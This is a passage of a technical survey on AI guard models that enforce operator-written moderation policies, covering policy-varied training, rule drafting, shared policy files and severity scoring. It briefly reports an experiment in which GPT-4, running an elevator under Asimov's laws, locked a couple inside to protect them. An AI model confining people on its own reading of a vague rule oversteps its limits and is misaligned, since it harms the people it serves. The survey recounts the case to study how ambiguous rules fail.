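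YuFeng-XGuard achieved F1 scores of 91% on added rules and 75% on widened and narrowed ones. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 49% and 7% without written reasoning, and caught only 4% of violations on the second test. But YuFeng-XGuard's precision on that test was 65%, so about a third of the texts it flagged did not violate the edited rules. The model would produce such false alarms if it kept applying a built-in standard after an operator had narrowed it. The published score combines widened and narrowed rules, so it does not show whether this was the cause.

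One demonstration in *YuFeng-XGuard* suggests that a model can still partly apply an old rule even when its verdict under the new one is correct. The demonstration uses the narrow terrorism rule mentioned earlier, which covers only text glorifying the leaders of recognized terrorist groups. The test text sympathizes with an armed group but praises no leader. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that the model correctly labeled it safe, but with a confidence of only 0.45, so more than half of the probability was still on harm categories. Some of that probability may have been justified, because the operator had narrowed only the terrorism category and left the neighboring category for extremist ideology unchanged.

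Ant Group's SingGuard team edited rules in similar ways and also varied how the rules were presented. *SingGuard* says a training prompt might contain the full list of rules, a few of them, or a single rule that may be unrelated to the text. The team merged rules, reworded them, cut them down to titles, and switched between numbering and lettering them. Without these changes, a model could learn that the third rule is about weapons and stop using its wording. Some edits added exceptions or changed how much evidence of intent a rule required, and the team worked out the correct label again after each edit.

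In its reasoning mode, SingGuard reached 74.2% accuracy on tests with changing rules, which means it got about one verdict in four wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for text and images, reached 64.7%.

### Which changes help

Liu and colleagues tested two simpler changes separately and together. In category deletion, they removed between one and five categories at random from the policy and renumbered the rest. In guideline editing, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, rewrite the policy so that a safe text became a violation. They then trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the results and ran the finance test again:

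| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Same data, duplicated | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Categories in shuffled order | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Category deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

More data did not help by itself, and guideline editing alone made the model flag everything. Every rewritten policy in that training set came with the label "unsafe", so the model may have learned that an unfamiliar policy means a violation, and the finance policy was also unfamiliar. Category deletion adds changed policies with the label "safe", because a safe text stays safe when a category is removed. This would explain why the two changes work so much better together. The sleeping-pill table includes edits 1 and 3 for the same reason.

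With both changes, the small model scored 0.83, compared with 0.65 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The results were weaker for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Training on a fixed policy had reduced its finance score from 0.81 to 0.75, and the varied policies brought it back only to 0.80. Naming the right category remained hard, with an F1 of 0.39 for the Llama model and 0.34 for Gemma.

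Neither change turns an unsafe text into a safe one, which is a limitation for an operator who wants to loosen a rule. Liu and colleagues left out such edits because a harmful text may break several rules at once, and an automatic rewrite could easily miss one. When they deleted categories, they made sure that an unsafe text still violated at least one remaining category. The trained model therefore had no examples of a rule change that permits something previously forbidden. YuFeng-XGuard and SingGuard both had such examples.

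### Using many unrelated rules

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) relied more on variety than on contradiction. They wanted a guard model to enforce any rule a business might set, such as a ban on offering discounts or a 60-day limit on returns. People wrote about 500 rules, language models helped expand these to 5,000, and the team combined and reworded them into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations between customers and company chatbots, and some of these conversations broke the policy. The resulting dataset is called DynaBench.

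GPT-4o labeled each conversation against one rule at a time, and a conversation counted as a violation if it broke any rule. Checking one rule at a time is easier to get right than judging all the rules together, as DynaGuard has to, so DynaGuard could in principle outperform the kind of model that labeled its training data.

DynaBench's 543 test examples share no rules with the training data. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.1% on them, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1%, even with the policy supplied as a custom category.

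Training on varied rules raised a model's score on DynaBench much more than training on ordinary safety data did. Hoover and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 26.7%. It scored 33.3% after training on ordinary safety data and 75.4% after training on DynaBench's policies. The DynaBench training also raised its score on WildGuard, a conventional safety benchmark, from 41.0% to 68.0%, although the training data contained no standard list of harms. Training on safety data produced a higher WildGuard score, 79.6%, so they trained the final model on both.

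A model trained on varied rules may still learn to judge whether a conversation looks like a violation without checking the rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, found that the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard often still called a conversation unsafe after they removed the rule that the conversation violated.

### A quick verdict or written reasoning

A model without special training can follow an unfamiliar rule fairly well if it writes out its reasoning first. In the Alibaba team's tests, written reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's F1 to 92% on newly added rules and to 71% on widened and narrowed categories. YuFeng-XGuard did about as well when it gave its verdict immediately. Training on varied rules can apparently replace much of the reasoning that a general model needs to do on every request.

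Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B averaged about 0.24 seconds per case when answering directly, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning.

DynaGuard can either reason before giving a label or give the label right away. About a third of its first-round training examples include reasoning before the label, and the operator's software selects a mode by supplying the opening marker of the output. Reasoning improved the trained model only slightly, raising F1 on DynaBench from 72.5% to 73.1% and the average on six safety benchmarks from 79.6% to 81.1%. An operator that screens live chat could reasonably use the quick mode by default and reasoning for appeals or difficult cases.

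SingGuard has a fast mode, a slow mode and a hybrid. In slow mode, the model gives a one-word verdict, then goes through the rules one by one and records whether each applies. The Ant Group team found that giving the verdict first could lead the model to justify it instead of checking it. During reinforcement learning, the team excluded the first word from the update, so that the model could be rewarded for reasoning that corrected a wrong verdict.

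In hybrid mode, SingGuard stops after the first word if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise continues to the reasoning. This works well for routine cases but could fail just after a rule change, because a model that still follows an old shortcut may be confidently wrong and stop before the reasoning that might have corrected it. The slow mode is safer for categories with recently edited rules.

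### Reasoning in ten internal tokens

Li and colleagues tried to keep most of the benefit of reasoning without the cost of writing it. Normally a language model converts its internal state into a token, then takes that token as input for the next step. Their system, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), skips the conversion for its reasoning steps. If $h_t$ is the internal state at step $t$, a small trained layer turns it directly into the next input:

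$$e_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}(h_t)$$

LPG takes ten of these steps, which the paper calls latent tokens. Four cover what the user wants, including any harmful aim hidden behind a role-play or a hypothetical, and six cover which rules apply. The model then writes a short verdict in ordinary words, such as "unsafe, policy 3", so a reviewer can look up the rule.

Since nobody can label a latent token directly, Li and colleagues first trained a teacher model to write out the same two stages of reasoning. They then trained LPG so that its internal state just before the verdict matched the teacher's. Without this step, accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 20 percentage points. They also trained LPG to reconstruct short summaries of the teacher's reasoning from its latent tokens, which made those tokens more likely to carry information about the user's intent and the relevant rules. To discourage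 memorization, they varied the lists of rules in the training examples.

The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 84.5% accuracy and an F1 of 77.9% across two benchmarks. It took 748 milliseconds per case, which was about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B-Thinking but about three times slower than Qwen3-4B without reasoning.

The accuracy figure averages two different results. LPG scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, a set of policy violations, and 72.2% on a harder version of DynaBench with reordered and removed rules. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard scored 81.7% and 71.8%, so nearly all of LPG's lead comes from GuardSet-X. LPG, unlike DynaGuard, had trained on other examples from GuardSet-X. The narrow lead on DynaBench is probably the better guide for an operator with entirely new rules.

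The latent tokens seem to help. With the same training data, the model scored 68.1% on the harder DynaBench without latent tokens and 72.2% with ten. With full written reasoning it scored 73.1%, at nearly five times the latency. Ten tokens recovered about four of the five points that reasoning added. Without written reasoning, though, a reviewer can see which rule the model applied but not why it classified the text as breaking that rule.

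### Whose judgment the model learns

All of these projects use language models to write rules, labels or explanations. This makes training on millions of examples affordable, but the guard model then learns another model's interpretation of the rules. If a rule depends on a word such as "encourages", the labeling model's output determines what counts as encouragement. *YuFeng-XGuard* acknowledges that automated judges may introduce or amplify social biases.

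A second model can catch careless mistakes, but it is less likely to catch an assumption that both models share. In Alibaba's pipeline, the model that writes the rules, the model that checks the labels and the guard model can all come from the Qwen3 family. Filtering by agreement also removes cases where the two models disagree, which are likely to include the borderline texts where an operator most needs a reliable verdict.

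Human review often has a similar blind spot. For CoPE, a tool based on GPT-4 labeled each text under two wordings of the same policy, and people mainly reviewed the texts whose labels differed. If the tool misapplied the policy in the same way both times, the labels matched and reviewers could miss the error.

A labeling model's idea of harm can also limit which rules the guard model trains on. Liu and colleagues told Claude to leave the policy unchanged if a text was benign. A cheerful message about a discount would therefore probably never count as a violation in their data, although a shop might have good reason to forbid it. The guard model may learn that only text that seems somewhat alarming can break a rule. DynaBench avoids this bias by including many rules unrelated to harm.

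Hoover and colleagues made the most direct check of machine-written labels. Three people reviewed 743 training examples, chosen to be harder than average, and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. This is reassuring about overall quality, but it implies that about one in 14 of these harder examples was mislabeled. The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the errors lean toward one view of harm.

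Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that contradictory training may reduce some biases, because a model cannot succeed by applying one fixed set of cultural assumptions. They have not tested this with a fairness audit. The argument is strongest for rules that spell out what they cover. When a rule simply forbids "offensive" content, the model most likely still gets the meaning of "offensive" from its training.

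## Writing category definitions that a model can apply

When a guard model reads rules at runtime, the operator controls its verdicts mainly through the wording of those rules, so careless wording directly affects the product. OpenAI observes that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, and that this can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering.

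Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence against members of listed groups. If the second rule also defines violence, the model has to apply the definition and the list instead of predicting what people find offensive.

### The parts of a usable rule

ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, a guide to using Zentropi's model in moderation software, recommends four parts for each labeler (a written policy set up to run on the model): an overview of the subject, definitions of key terms, a section on how to interpret ambiguous language, and a definition of labels that lists what the label includes and excludes.

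OpenAI recommends a similar structure for gpt-oss-safeguard, plus four to six short borderline examples, some that violate the policy and some that don't. Its guide also advises operators to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", to send ambiguous cases to a person, and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

The overview matters because a rule without a stated scope can apply to text it wasn't meant to cover. The narrowed Medicine rule in *YuFeng-XGuard* includes a line instructing the model to classify text as safe unless it encourages readers to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. A model that followed this line literally would classify a bomb recipe as safe. The model probably applies the line only to medical texts, but the operator could make this clear by adding the word "medical".

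A model must also be able to apply each criterion using only the text and the policy. ROOST notes, for example, that CoPE can't determine whether a link is malicious. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that depended on whether a claim was true or what its author intended. The pharmacy assistant's operator would have the same problem with a rule against recommending unlicensed pharmacies. The guard model could flag answers that name a pharmacy, and ordinary code could look up the license. YuFeng-XGuard's narrowed terrorism rule also depends on outside information, though less obviously. It refers to recognized terrorist groups without listing them, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training about which groups are recognized.

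Operators can easily create conflicts between rules by accident. For example, YuFeng-XGuard's two sample rules on medicines conflict on the sleeping-pill question, so pasting both into one prompt would give the model contradictory instructions. The template accepts several rules at once but has no separate place to rank them, and the Alibaba team warns that the model may handle contradictory rules poorly. The operator would have to write the ranking into the definitions and test whether the model follows it.

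Ranking the rules doesn't help if their terms are vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The laws rank preventing harm to humans above obeying them, but nothing defined "harm". When told of a deadly virus and a lockdown, the model locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. It later released them under the same ranking, because further confinement might do more harm than good.

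Published templates can have gaps too. OpenAI's sample spam policy uses severity levels 0, 2, 3 and 4, and has the model lower the severity by one if a case is unclear. An unclear level 2 case would therefore move to level 1, which the policy doesn't define.

### A medical-advice rule in three drafts

This example is an illustration with invented rules and texts. The verdicts are those a careful reader would reach, not the output of a model. Suppose the operator of the general chatbot wants to screen its answers for medical advice and starts with this rule:

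> **Draft 1.** Block inappropriate medical advice.

The word "inappropriate" leaves the real decision to the model, so the operator replaces it with a definition:

> **Draft 2.** Block medical advice, which means any text that names a diagnosis, a treatment or a dose.

This is much clearer, but it covers leaflets, novels and emergency warnings. The third draft uses the format recommended for Zentropi labelers, with a ranking added at the end:

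```
DRAFT 3

OVERVIEW
Answers that give someone personal medical advice.

DEFINITION OF TERMS
Personal: about the user, or a real person the user asks about.
Diagnosis: a statement that someone has a particular condition.
Treatment change: an instruction to start or stop a medicine,
or to change its dose.

INTERPRETATION OF LANGUAGE
Hedged statements ("this could be shingles") count as diagnoses.

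DEFINITION OF LABELS
Violates (1):
  A. Gives a personal diagnosis.
  B. Tells someone to make a personal treatment change.
Does not violate (0):
  C. Repeats general information, such as the dose on a leaflet.
  D. Warns of a possible emergency and says to call for help.
  E. Describes illness or treatment in fiction.
If rules conflict: B wins over C, D and E.
C, D and E win over A.
```

| Test answer | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
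|---|---|---|---|
| "The leaflet says adults can take one tablet every eight hours." | Unclear | Violates | Safe |
| "Your rash is shingles, so you can skip the doctor." | Violates | Violates | Violates |
| "Those could be signs of a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." | Unclear | Violates | Safe |
| "In the novel, the doctor tells Anna she has tuberculosis." | Safe | Violates | Safe |
| "This could be a stroke. Call an ambulance, and double your blood pressure tablets while you wait." | Violates | Violates | Violates |

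Three verdicts change between draft 1 and draft 2. Draft 2 gives a definite verdict for every text, but the operator would consider three of the five wrong, and draft 3 corrects those. The stroke answer violates all three drafts, but under draft 3 this depends on the ranking, because the answer also fits the emergency exception. Blocking the whole answer would withhold the advice to call an ambulance, so the operator needs to choose an action that keeps that advice.

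Draft 3 still has gaps. "Many people with your symptoms turn out to have shingles" could be read as a hedged diagnosis or as general information. The operator could add a line for such cases, but can't anticipate all of them. He et al. note that lawmakers sometimes leave language broad on purpose so that a law can cover situations nobody foresaw. Courts can then correct bad readings on appeal, but a guard model has no similar check unless the operator sends unclear cases to people.

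Detail is also useful only up to a point. For long policies with several categories, OpenAI suggests compressing each one to 300–600 tokens. ROOST says teams using Zentropi's newer CoPE-B-A4B don't need to compress their policies to fit them in the prompt. But the model may not follow every line of a policy, even if it fits.

### Adding, widening and narrowing a category

Most later changes to a policy add a category, widen one or narrow one. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives one example of each, which also shows how that kind of edit can go wrong.

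The new category in the demonstration covers prohibited and restricted goods for an online marketplace. Its definition is a long list that includes weapons, medical devices, pesticides, transportation equipment, and "wildlife and hunting tools". The model assigned this category, with a confidence of 0.67, to the request to market a mousetrap as able to catch weasels. The model's explanation mentions wildlife protection laws and the lack of ecological safeguards, neither of which appears in the definition.

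The Alibaba team presents this as a success, and a marketplace might want to ban weasel traps. But whoever wrote "hunting tools" was probably not thinking of mousetraps. Read literally, the same list also covers bicycles, thermometers and ant bait. The words "prohibited and restricted" may be meant to limit it to goods that some law controls, but the rule doesn't name the law. A better entry might cover "devices advertised for catching wild animals other than mice and rats". That would still include this trap, because of how the seller wants to advertise it, but exclude ordinary mousetraps.

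YuFeng-XGuard returns only one category per text, so a new category can also take texts from existing ones. For example, a request for an illegal gun might move from Dangerous Weapons to the new category. If the new category has a higher threshold or a milder action, adding it weakens the screening of such requests.

In the second demonstration, a social media platform extends its pornography category to detailed descriptions of non-private body parts. The rule applies only when a description uses more than three adjectives and the context is intimate or suggestive. The test sentence describes a woman's "delicate, slender, porcelain-white fingers" tracing the "smooth, elegant curve of her collarbone". The model flags it with a confidence of 0.90.

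Whether this is correct depends on whether one counts adjectives for each body part or in total, which the rule doesn't specify. The fingers have three adjectives and the curve of the collarbone has two, so neither has more than three, but together they have five. The model's explanation assigns four adjectives to the collarbone and then lists five, three of which describe the fingers. The number in the rule doesn't settle this case, though it makes the rule look exact, and it has little to do with why a platform would object to the sentence. Widening a category this way could also catch much ordinary romantic fiction, so an operator should test the new wording on texts it wants to keep.

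Narrowing a category can remove more than intended. YuFeng-XGuard's terrorism category, as published, covers promoting terrorism, glorifying it and giving instructions for it. To reduce false alarms, the third demonstration narrows the rule so that the model flags text "only" if it glorifies the leaders of recognized groups. This correctly allows the sympathetic comment about an armed group described earlier, but it also excludes attack instructions and praise for an attack that doesn't mention a leader. Another category, such as Dangerous Weapons, might catch some of these texts, but the operator can't rely on that. The narrowed Medicine rule similarly excludes unqualified diagnoses, which the category was originally meant to catch.

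Keeping the existing criteria and adding an exception for the texts that caused the false alarms is usually safer. This works well when the full policy is in the prompt. With YuFeng-XGuard's built-in categories, however, operators can't read the standard they would be adding the exception to. They have to either accept that or replace the standard with a written rule that may omit something.

### Using disagreement to find unclear wording

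Authors are poor judges of whether their own rules are clear, because they already know what they meant. Chakrabarti and colleagues developed a method called binocular labeling to find unclear passages. It has five steps:

1. The team writes a policy. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it with the same meaning but wording as different as possible, and people tidy up the result.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4, labels a collection of texts under the rewritten policy, then labels the same texts under the original.
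3. People set aside every text that received the same label twice. They review only the disagreements and decide which label is more faithful to the original policy.
4. The team revises the original policy to clarify the passages that caused trouble, using its own observations and the tool's explanations.
5. The team has the new policy rewritten and repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

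Here F1 measures agreement between two sets of labels, with neither treated as the truth. If both versions flag $a$ texts, only the original flags $b$, and only the rewrite flags $c$, then:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, both versions flag 90, only the original flags 8, and only the rewrite flags 10. F1 is then 180/198, or about 0.91, which is high enough to stop. People have read only the 18 texts on which the versions disagree, instead of all 1,000. F1 ignores texts that neither version flags, because otherwise a policy with very few violations would score well almost automatically.

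For draft 3 of the medical rule, the rewrite might replace "a statement that someone has a particular condition" with "telling someone what is wrong with them". If the shingles sentence received different labels under the two wordings, the team would know to clarify how the policy treats statements about people with similar symptoms.

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Draft 2 would probably do very well on this test, since almost any paraphrase of "names a diagnosis, a treatment or a dose" would flag all five answers. A vague rule can pass too, because if the rewrite changes "offensive" to "objectionable", GPT-4 may apply the same unstated idea of offensiveness to both wordings.

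Agreement between two runs of one tool also doesn't show that people, or another guard model, would agree. Chakrabarti and colleagues' 0.9 standard for a clear policy refers to agreement between people, but this loop measures SafetyKit's agreement with itself. The team also revised the text to help SafetyKit interpret it more accurately. An operator who borrows the method should therefore run it with the guard model they plan to use.

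He et al. revise rules to reduce disagreement among a panel of language models. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, these revisions made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent. Telling the models how to interpret the rules, much as courts follow principles for reading statutes, also improved consistency. A panel tests wording more rigorously than one tool does, though models with similar training may still misread a rule in the same way.

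To find out whether a policy produces the verdicts an organization wants, people have to label some texts that haven't first been filtered by agreement. Vys' *Part 1*, an editorial from a child-safety organization that worked with Zentropi, describes doing this for a policy on teenage self-harm. The team labeled more than 1,100 items under two versions of the policy, one for ages 13–15 and one for ages 13–17. It included extra examples of content that should always come down, because such content is too rare for a random sample to contain enough of it.

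The two versions differ because of judgments about teenagers, which comparing paraphrases could not have supplied. For example, the policy for ages 13–15 removes posts expressing active suicidal thoughts, while the policy for ages 13–17 keeps them behind a warning and out of recommendations. Vys accepted more mistaken removals for the younger group because there is weaker evidence that recovery stories help younger teenagers. Hand-labeled sets like this take a lot of work, and the affected labels need rechecking whenever the policy changes.

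### Policies as files that organizations can share

Writing every policy from scratch is a lot of work for a small company. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by IBM Research to put policies into a standard file format so that organizations can exchange them. IBM released the format, sample policies and supporting software as open source in August 2026. ROOST has a similar aim with "Policy Packs", a shared library of policies for models that accept them at runtime.

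An IBM policy is a YAML file, a plain text format that both people and software can read. Each file covers a group of related risks. Part of the medical rule might look like this (the content is invented, but the fields are IBM's):

```
risk_group: medical_advice
risk_group_id: 20
description: Health answers from a general chatbot
policy_version: v1.0
risks:
  - risk: treatment_change
    risk_id: 20.1
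    description: Requests about changing a medicine
    reason_denial: TREATMENT_CHANGE
    short_reply_type: PARTIAL_RESPONSE
    exception: MEDICAL_ADVICE_EXCEPTION
    policy:
      reply_cannot_contain:
        - Instructions to start or stop a medicine,
          or to change its dose
      reply_may_contain:
        - Advice to call an ambulance
        - The dose printed on a leaflet
```

The two lists at the end set out what an answer must not contain and what it may. The reply type determines how the application responds. IBM's options include an explicit refusal, a polite redirection and a transfer to a person. "Partial response" means answering only the safe parts, which would suit the stroke answer. "Exception" is used in the programming sense of a named signal that the software raises when a violation occurs, so exceptions to the rule itself have to go in the lists.

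Baracaldo and colleagues illustrate the format with two alcohol policies for different markets. Under the first, for places where adults may drink, the model refuses to help minors get beer but can give information about the legal drinking age. Under the second, for places that prohibit alcohol, the model refuses even to give recipes that contain it and suggests non-alcoholic drinks instead. Software can convert these policy files into criteria for Granite Guardian 4.1, IBM's guard model, or use them to generate training data.

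The format has no fields for defining terms or stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict, so policy writers have to put this information in the free text. The format also doesn't ensure that the text is precise. For example, the sample policy on underage drinking prohibits information that "normalizes" it but doesn't define the word.

IBM also provides a tool that compares policies and flags anything one allows and another forbids. It would presumably flag the two alcohol policies, although they conflict only if an operator applies both to the same request. The tool matches policies by topic similarity, and Baracaldo and colleagues advise having experts check its results.

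The tool was built after a trial in which people spent a lot of time finding overlaps by hand. Five specialists, including lawyers and AI scientists, revised policies for 102 risks drawn largely from existing benchmarks and frameworks, and a sixth person with real authority in the organization decided which policies to approve. Merging duplicates and regrouping risks reduced the set to 80. In a second trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy and copied the files into Word to edit them.

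Participants in both trials found the format easy to understand, though there were only nine of them. They concentrated on what answers could and couldn't contain, and mostly ignored the fields for reply types and exceptions. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that software developers can fill these in later. But whether a teenager asking about alcohol is refused, redirected or referred to a person is also a policy decision, and developers might end up making it instead of the lawyers who wrote the rule.

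## Whether a score measures confidence or severity

Most guard models return a score with each label. For an operator who wants to be only slightly stricter or more lenient, changing the threshold on that score is less work than rewriting a definition. The threshold could be low for children and high for adults, but this works only if more harmful texts get higher scores. In most guard models the score measures confidence, and the models aren't trained to be more confident about more harmful texts.

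### Where the confidence score comes from

Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the operator's software takes the logits of those two tokens and ignores the rest. A function called the softmax then turns the two logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

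The second form shows that the score depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 0.2 gives 0.55, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. Wang and Li use this formula for OpenGuardrails. YuFeng-XGuard's score is the probability of one category code among many, but it is the same kind of number.

Ignoring the other tokens can hide a malfunction. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 6%, "safe" 4%, and unrelated tokens the other 90%, the formula still returns 0.60. An operator can catch this by checking that the two labels together hold most of the probability.

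The meaning of the score comes from training. Suppose the training data contains many similar texts, and annotators marked a share $q$ of them unsafe. If the model gives all of these texts the score $p$, the usual training loss averages

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = q$. A perfectly trained model would therefore output the share of such texts that annotators mark unsafe. The loss doesn't depend on how much harm a text could do. If every annotator marks both a mild insult and a set of bomb instructions unsafe, both texts have a target of 1.

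### Why confidence makes a poor strictness dial

The table below uses invented scores for two messages to a general chatbot.

| Message | Possible harm | Confidence | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain, mild insult | Slight | 0.99 | Block | Block |
| A question about weapons that could come from a hobbyist or an attacker | Grave | 0.55 | Block | Allow |

If an operator raises the threshold to be more lenient with adults, the guard model will allow the weapons question before the insult. The operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.99 to allow the insult too, and the guard model would then block very little.

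Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, warns that probability and severity can differ. It compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might consider the second more severe. The filters it describes block content based on probability alone.

According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filters in its cloud service return both a probability and a severity for each kind of harm. In one sample response, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. By default, the API blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level, while the web console uses only probability. The same setting can therefore block different texts depending on whether the operator enters it through the API or the console.

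Blocking whenever either score is high would catch the weapons question if its severity were high, but it would also keep blocking the insult, whose probability is high. Adding a second score this way can only increase blocking, so an operator who wants to allow mild harm needs a rule that checks severity separately.

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely confidence follows severity in guard models. It defined four levels of harm for each of 11 topics and labeled 988 chatbot answers by level. The average probability that Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge assigned to "unsafe" did not rise steadily with severity. Llama Guard 3's average was above 0.9 at every level, which leaves little room to distinguish a mild violation from a grave one.

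Confidence does carry some information about severity, however. Llama Guard 3 detected 10% of the mildest violations, 46% at the second level, 77% at the third and 75% at the fourth. Yin and colleagues also compared rankings by confidence and by severity for 279 questions that each had several answers. The two rankings matched for most questions, conflicting for 56 with Llama Guard 3 and 70 with MD-Judge. But an operator with a single threshold has to compare things as different as an insult and a question about weapons, which is harder than comparing two answers to one question.

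Yin and colleagues trained a model, BingoGuard, to predict the severity level as a separate task. Its average F1 on this task was 78.4%, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o with five worked examples. Five levels, including "safe", give an operator only four places to put a cut-off.

### How FlexGuard scores severity

FlexGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues introduced in February 2026, replaces the levels with a severity score from 0 to 100. It writes out eight reasoning steps, then outputs a risk category and the score. This takes longer than reading one token's probability, but the score doesn't depend on how sure the model is of the word "unsafe".

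The scale has five tiers. The examples here paraphrase the rubric for violence in a chatbot's answers:

| Tier | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0–20 | A refusal, or a statement that violence is illegal |
| Low | 21–40 | An angry wish to hit someone |
| Moderate | 41–60 | A threat of revenge with no plan |
| High | 61–80 | A route to the place where an attack will happen |
| Extreme | 81–100 | A full plan with a weapon, a time and a place |

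An operator can set the threshold at a tier boundary. Ding and colleagues suggest 20 for strict rules, 40 for moderate ones and 60 for loose ones.

Public training data rarely has severity scores, so the team had a larger language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, produce them. They gave this judge model the rubric and texts from two public datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. For each text, it wrote its reasoning, a category and a raw score.

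The judge's rubric measures more than severity. For user prompts, it adds points if the intent is clear and subtracts points for vague wording. The ambiguous weapons question therefore still loses points, though probably fewer than it would on a confidence scale. The rubric adds 3 points if the risky theme fills at least half of the text, so a bomb recipe could score slightly lower inside a long story than on its own. It also assigns an action to each tier of user prompt, from a normal answer to an outright refusal.

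The scores can also look more exact than they are. The judge's rubric starts each tier from a base of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, then adds or subtracts a few points. In the paper's sample output, FlexGuard scores a description of torture at 94 by adding 8, 3 and 3 to a base of 80. The final tier is right, but the rubric has no base of 80. Ding and colleagues also sampled FlexGuard's output with some randomness and averaged three runs. They don't report how much a text's score varies between runs, which an operator would need to know for texts near a threshold.

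### An earlier policy inside the severity score

Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix already label each text safe or unsafe, and the judge's raw scores sometimes contradict those labels. Ding and colleagues treated the labels as coarse but reliable, so they rescaled every raw score to fit. If $r'$ is the raw score, the training target $r$ is:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.4\,r' & \text{if the source dataset said safe} \\ 40 + 0.6\,r' & \text{if the source dataset said unsafe} \end{cases}$$

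Safe texts end up between 0 and 40, and unsafe texts between 40 and 100. A raw score of 70 becomes $0.4 \times 70 = 28$ if the source said safe, and $40 + 0.6 \times 70 = 82$ if it said unsafe. The effect on other raw scores is just as large:

| Judge's raw score | Source said safe | Source said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (benign) | 4 (benign) | 46 (moderate) |
| 35 (low) | 14 (benign) | 61 (high) |
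| 70 (high) | 28 (low) | 82 (extreme) |
| 95 (extreme) | 38 (low) | 97 (extreme) |

The rescaling builds an earlier policy into the score. A text's target can't exceed 40 if the source's annotators labeled it safe, however high the judge rates it. A text that the judge rates low can get a target of 61, above the threshold for loose rules, because annotators working under someone else's policy labeled it unsafe. FlexGuard learns to reproduce these targets for new texts, so an operator who moves the threshold is still using the source datasets' definitions of what is safe.

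Some evidence supports rescaling. On 1,000 texts, it raised the judge's agreement with human annotators from 69.9% to 72.1% for prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% for answers. In a version of FlexGuard trained without reinforcement learning, it raised the average F1 on answers from 75.3% to 77.7%. The corresponding figures for prompts are unusable because the row without rescaling lists an average of 67.0%, which is impossibly lower than its minimum of 73.1%.

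FlexGuard's training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate the judge's written reasoning, with the rescaled score at the end. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces several outputs for each text and training favors the ones with higher rewards. For a target $r$ and a predicted score $\hat{r}$, the reward is:

$$R = \pm 1 + 2 - \frac{4\,|\hat{r} - r|}{\max(r,\,100 - r)}$$

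The first term is +1 for the right category and −1 for the wrong one. The rest ranges from 2 for a score that matches the target to −2 for the largest possible error. If the target is 82 and the model outputs 62 with the right category, the reward is $1 + 2 - 80/82$, or about 2.02 out of 3. Removing the score part of the reward lowered the average F1 on prompts from 81.8% to 69.7%, so most of the benefit depends on that part.

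Given the same target, the reward is the same for a 4-point error anywhere on the scale. But an error of that size can change the verdict near an operator's threshold, as when a score is 58 instead of 62 and the threshold is 60. Training without fixing the threshold in advance has this drawback, which seems reasonable to accept.

### One test under three levels of strictness

Ding and colleagues also built a benchmark, FlexBench, to measure how well a guard model works when the strictness changes. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot answers, all in English and drawn from public datasets. A language model proposed a category and a tier for each text, human annotators corrected the proposals in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The prompts and the answers each include 1,000 benign texts and 250 from each of the other four tiers.

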